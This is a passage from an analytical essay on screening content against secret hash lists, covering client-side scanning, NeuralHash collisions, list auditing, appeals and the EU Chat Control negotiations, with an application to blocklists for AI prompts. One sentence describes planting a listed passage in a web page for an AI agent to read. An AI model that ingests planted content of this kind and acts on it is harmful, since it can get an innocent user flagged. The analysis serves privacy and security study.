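A check can also change what people do. In *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), fourteen security researchers warn that client-side scanning could discourage lawful speech. The paper is the best-known case against this kind of scanning, in which software on a user's own device looks for listed content, usually before the device encrypts it.

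There is some evidence that surveillance has this effect. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after the June 2013 revelations about US surveillance. Those programmes collected far more than matches, so the study may overstate the effect of a matches-only check. But people who aren't on a list can still worry about it. For example, a teenager who wants to ask an AI model about drugs may decide not to because they don't know whether the question is listed.

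A supporter could reply that if the list contains only known abuse images, the teenager is mistaken. But the teenager can't check what the list contains, so the strength of the reply depends on whether anyone trustworthy can.

### Mistakes and planted matches

The second premise depends on the check being accurate. In *Caballes*, Justice Souter dissented because dogs make mistakes. He wrote, "The infallible dog, however, is a creature of legal fiction", and pointed to a study Illinois had cited, in which dogs in artificial tests gave false alerts 12.5% to 60% of the time. After a false alert, the police search an innocent person's car.

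Exact matching with a long cryptographic hash comes much closer to being infallible. Souter's objection that drug-sniffing dogs make mistakes applies mainly to perceptual hashes, similarity matching and classifiers, which can produce far more false flags than correct ones when misuse is rare.

People can also cause false matches deliberately. Within 48 hours after the code for Apple's perceptual hash, NeuralHash, was published, anonymous users had made images whose hashes matched those of other chosen images, according to Abelson and colleagues. An attacker could send such an image to a journalist.

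Even a hash that never produces false matches can't stop an attacker from planting material that is on the list. Abelson and colleagues note that people already harass journalists by sending them abuse images and then reporting the journalists. Someone could also hide a listed passage in a web page and wait for an AI agent to read it. The match would be correct, but the agent's user would have done nothing wrong.

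### Illegal images and ordinary questions

The third premise is most convincing for known child abuse images, which almost nobody may lawfully possess. Even these call for different responses in different cases. *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) describes teenagers who willingly exchange images of themselves, and people who forward an abuse image in disgust or as a misguided joke. Levy and Robinson think such forwarding accounts for many of the 29.4 million reports that the US clearing house, NCMEC, received in 2021.

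A list for AI prompts would also contain items that people can have for good reasons.

| Listed item | Who might have a good reason to send it | Is having it usually illegal? |
|---|---|---|
| Known abuse image | Almost nobody outside authorised investigations | Yes |
| Phishing address | Someone who has received the scam | No |
| Jailbreak | A security researcher or a journalist | No |
| Passage from unpublished virus research | Its author, a peer reviewer or a colleague | Depends on the material and how they got it |

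For the last three, a check is more like the heat-sensing camera than the dog, because it can reveal lawful activity. A match may still justify a warning or a closer look, but the argument that nobody had anything legitimate to hide no longer applies.

The word "listed" also changes meaning between the premises. In the second, it means whatever the list holder has put on the list, but in the third it has to mean content that nobody may legitimately have. The cryptography supports only the second premise. If the list holder added a political cartoon, the protocol would hide everyone's other images just as well, and its security proof would still be correct.

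### How a list might grow

Abelson and colleagues argue that once a scanning system exists, only policy prevents governments from using it for other purposes. They cite Green Dam, software that China required on new PCs from 2009. Its makers presented it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported matches to the authorities.

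Low cost would make it easier to expand the list, because the list holder would pay almost nothing extra to look for another kind of content. Abelson and colleagues point out that democracies limit searches partly by making them expensive, and that the average US wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020. At the prices assumed earlier, a billion private lookups with an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF) would cost about $3.

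Levy and Robinson, technical directors at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its parent agency, GCHQ, wrote the most detailed reply, though they were not stating government policy. They found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations, and objected to judging it separately from the moderators and investigators who handle its results.

Levy and Robinson also give figures for the problem scanning is meant to address. In 2021 the UK's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC and passed 20,038 to local police. That year, police arrested or interviewed more than 6,500 people over child abuse offences and protected more than 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson acknowledge that they can't connect individual reports with convictions, so these figures don't show how much would be lost without scanning.

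The two sides disagree about whose interests scanning serves. Abelson and colleagues argue that scanning works against the device's owner, whereas antivirus software protects the owner. Levy and Robinson reply that antivirus and fraud-detection tools can incriminate users too, and that scanning can protect people from receiving abuse images. They cite a survey of 9,410 adults in eight European countries, in which more than 75% considered detecting child abuse at least as important as personal privacy. This result is a reason to take scanning for such images seriously, but it is weak evidence about whether the same people would accept a secret list of questions for AI models.

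The two papers agree more about the danger of a hidden list than their conclusions suggest. Levy and Robinson accept that a government could pressure the list's compilers, an insider could tamper with the list, or a regulator with wider responsibilities could use it for something else. Their first safeguard is human review. If someone secretly adds a picture of a cat to the list, the company's moderator will see the cat and stop the case before it reaches the police.

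That protects the picture's owner from arrest, but a stranger has still seen the picture. This protection also fails if the person misusing the list only needs to know that a match occurred, a risk Levy and Robinson call unauthorised tracking.

Abelson and colleagues classify a system as a user's device or a company's server by asking whether people are meant to treat it as a private space. An ordinary AI service is a borderline case, since the provider can read the prompt anyway. A model that runs on the user's laptop or on encrypted data is much more private, so their objection is strongest in some of the arrangements where a private membership test would be most useful.

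### Checking a list that few people may read

Levy and Robinson think the problem of the hidden list is fairly easy to fix technically. Researchers have proposed several safeguards, each of which rules out a different kind of cheating.

**Several organisations can vouch for each entry.** Apple planned to use a hash only if child safety organisations under two different governments had supplied it. Thomas and colleagues let the user's device check such approvals itself:

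1. Each organisation signs the hash of every item that it considers harmful.
2. The list holder encrypts each signature with a key made from the item's keyed hash, and stores it with the entry.
3. If a device finds a match, it already has the keyed hash and can decrypt the signatures.
4. If there are too few valid signatures, the device treats the item as harmless.

The signatures prove which organisations approved the entry, without revealing the other entries. Each signature adds 64 bytes, so a list of a million entries grows from about 98 megabytes with one signature per entry to 226 megabytes with three.

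Requiring more than one organisation to submit a hash helps only if the organisations are independent. Abelson and colleagues ask what Apple would have done if Russia and Belarus had submitted the same hashes. Apple could also have dropped the rule under pressure. They note that Apple had already moved Chinese users' iCloud data to centres controlled by a state-owned company and removed a Russian opposition voting app from its store.

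An attacker could also trick honest organisations into approving a hash that matches unrelated content. The attacker could alter a real abuse image until its perceptual hash matched that of a photo from the Tiananmen Square protests. Both organisations would see an abuse image and sign its hash, and the list would then flag the protest photo too. Long cryptographic hashes prevent this attack.

**Users can confirm that they all have the same list.** Without this check, the list holder could send a dissident a different list from everyone else's. In the design by Thomas and colleagues, the list holder hashes the scrambled list and adds the hash to a public log. Each device then hashes its own copy and checks that the two hashes match. Outside witnesses can also sign the state of the log, which makes it hard to show different logs to different people.

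Levy and Robinson suggest a similar method for a list on a server. The server would publish a fingerprint of the list, and every query would depend on that fingerprint, so a query would fail if the server had changed the list.

These checks prove that everyone is screened against the same list, but the list holder can still target one person with an entry that matches only them. If only one employee has a particular draft of a memo, the list holder can find them by adding that draft to the global list.

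**The list holder can prove that a particular item is not on the list.** *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) proposes such proofs for lawful content, as well as a way for outside groups to certify the whole list.

The small OPRF example shows one way to prove absence. The list holder's secret key was 5, and its published list contained 13 and 9. Suppose a newspaper asks about a photo whose hash is 4:

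1. The list holder calculates 4⁵ = 12, modulo 23, and publishes the result.
2. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the same secret exponent turns 4 into 12 and the public number 8 into 16.
3. Anyone can see that 12 is not on the published list.

The newspaper learns neither the key nor the hidden items. A human rights group could use this method to check a set of well-known protest photos whenever the list changed.

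It works only for items that someone thinks to ask about, and with exact matching of text it covers only one wording.

**A log can record every change to the list.** A list holder might add an item on Monday, collect the matches and delete the item on Friday. The design by Thomas and colleagues records each version of the list as a new entry in a log. The log is a Merkle tree, so a short proof can show that an older log is the beginning of the current one. The proof would fail if the list holder had removed Monday's version from the log.

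Anyone can check that the log is complete and see how often the list changed, but outsiders need an auditor to find out what changed. Auditors with special access can request the hidden items behind each version and recompute the hashes.

### Encryption that opens only for a fixed set

A court or government can order someone who holds an ordinary master key to decrypt any past message. With set-limited encryption, the key holder cannot decrypt content that was not on the list when the user encrypted it.

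Apple's 2021 protocol already worked partly this way. In the earlier example, the server could open a voucher made with table entry 13 only if the photo's hash was 3. A server with a million-row table can therefore open vouchers for at most a million different hashes.

If Apple later added a photo to the table, vouchers made with the old table would stay sealed. The server could match the photo only in new uploads, or in old uploads if phones made new vouchers for them.

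Bartusek, Garg and colleagues (2023) build on Apple's protocol in *End-to-End Secure Messaging with Traceability Only for Illegal Content*. Their system lets a messaging service identify who sent a message if its content is in a set chosen in advance. It protects people who send anything else, even if the service generated the keys dishonestly.

For an AI service, this could protect years of stored conversations from a later change in the list, but not future conversations, because the provider could issue a new table in the next software update. Anyone could see in the public log that the table had changed, and users could refuse the update if the provider let them.

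### Whether the entries belong there

None of these methods can prove that an entry belongs on the list. A signature shows that an organisation approved a hash, and a log shows when it was added, but a person still has to examine the item and judge it. Thomas and colleagues explicitly leave this judgement outside their protocol, and Scheffler and colleagues conclude that technology alone can't fully resolve the question of trust.

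Auditing a sample is a poor way to find a single bad entry. If an auditor inspects 10,000 random entries on a list of a million, the sample has only a 1% chance of including the bad one. Reading the whole list at one minute per entry would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. Once auditors have finished the original list, the log lets them concentrate on additions. If the list grew by 1,000 entries a day, two or three people could read all the new entries at that pace.

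Auditors of abuse images can apply a legal definition, although Levy and Robinson note that current law makes it difficult to give them access. Dangerous questions about viruses have no comparable definition, so a biologist and a security official could agree on every fact about a passage and still disagree about whether it belongs on the list.

A blocklist for prompts would need published rules for what goes on it, as well as cryptography. Auditors would also need to see each item in context, since a few words can be misleading on their own.

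### Appealing against a secret entry

The design by Thomas and colleagues reveals a match only to the user's device, so the user can decide whether to appeal. To appeal, the user shows the item and its decrypted signatures to a court, a journalist or the public. The organisations can't deny having listed the item, because nobody else could have made their signatures.

The drawback is that the user also reveals having the item. They could appeal anonymously or ask a journalist to conceal their name. Keeping the proof may also be dangerous if the police can force the user to unlock their phone, so Thomas and colleagues suggest the software might need to delete each result immediately unless the user asks to keep it. They also assume that the list holder will correct the list after a well-founded complaint. If the list holder ignores complaints, the system can become a censorship tool that the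 public has no way to stop, even though its use is visible.

If only the provider learns the result, the user may not know there is anything to appeal. Scheffler and colleagues propose a protocol that eventually notifies users of false matches, so they could complain, though only after the provider had received the match.

With exact matching, the provider could safely show the user which passage matched. The passage is already in the user's prompt, so this reveals only that this one passage is listed. The provider could also name the category and the organisations that approved the entry. The user would then know whether to argue that the passage is harmless or that they had a good reason to send it.

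A similarity match is harder to appeal than an exact match because the listed text may differ from the user's. If the listed text is secret, an independent reviewer could compare the two and explain the decision to the user without revealing the listed text.

A successful appeal should also help other people who matched the same entry. If the provider kept no record of who they are, their devices could save the hashes of matched items and check them again whenever the list changes. But saving these hashes creates the same danger as saving proof for an appeal.

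### What the law allows

European lawmakers are debating much the same question in negotiations on a child sexual abuse regulation that critics call "Chat Control". The European Commission's original 2022 proposal included scanning end-to-end encrypted messages. By June 2026, the EU institutions had provisionally agreed to exclude them, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), but the final text could still change.

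EU member states' November 2025 position also dropped an explicit duty to scan all private messages, according to a report quoted in Tsai (2025), *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*. Critics quoted there say the position would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily".

A temporary EU regulation, 2026/1881, allows companies to search unencrypted messages for child abuse material until 3 April 2028. The EU adopted it in July 2026. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) describes it as an extension of the existing arrangement.

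The dispute is now about what should replace it. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes the main choice as either allowing companies to scan all users if they wish or requiring them to scan only suspects. A German diplomatic cable of 18 November gives the positions in more detail.

| Who | Known abuse images | New images | Grooming | Whose messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
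| At least nine member states | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any user's |
| Several other member states | Yes | Yes | No | Any user's |
| Some member states | Yes | No | No | Any user's |
| European Parliament | Yes | No | No | Specific users', with approval in advance |

The Parliament's position conflicts with the matches-only argument because it requires suspicion before someone's messages can be checked. That requirement would be unnecessary if checking innocent people did not reduce their privacy. The broadest position also goes beyond what the argument can justify, because detecting new images and grooming requires classifiers, which expose some innocent people by mistake.

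The negotiations offer some support to both sides of the debate over whether lists will grow. At least nine governments want to scan for more than known images, as critics of scanning predicted. But the institutions have removed encrypted messages from the proposal, which shows that political opposition can narrow a scanning system's scope before the law passes.

The talks had not produced a permanent law by the start of December. A round at the end of September ended without a deal, according to Breyer's *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (2026). Breyer is a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against mass scanning. EU ambassadors were due to discuss a new mandate on 2 December, and the next round of talks is scheduled for 8 December. If those talks fail, the temporary regulation will stay in force.

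US federal law requires providers to report child abuse material they find, but not to search for it. In certain serious cases, an Indian court or authorised official can order a large messaging service to identify who first sent a message, without requiring the service to scan everyone's messages.

These laws leave much of AI screening unsettled. The EU rules were written for messages between people, and a prompt has no human recipient. Even if they applied to prompts, they would cover only child sexual abuse, so an AI provider could not use them to justify a list of jailbreaks or passages about viruses.
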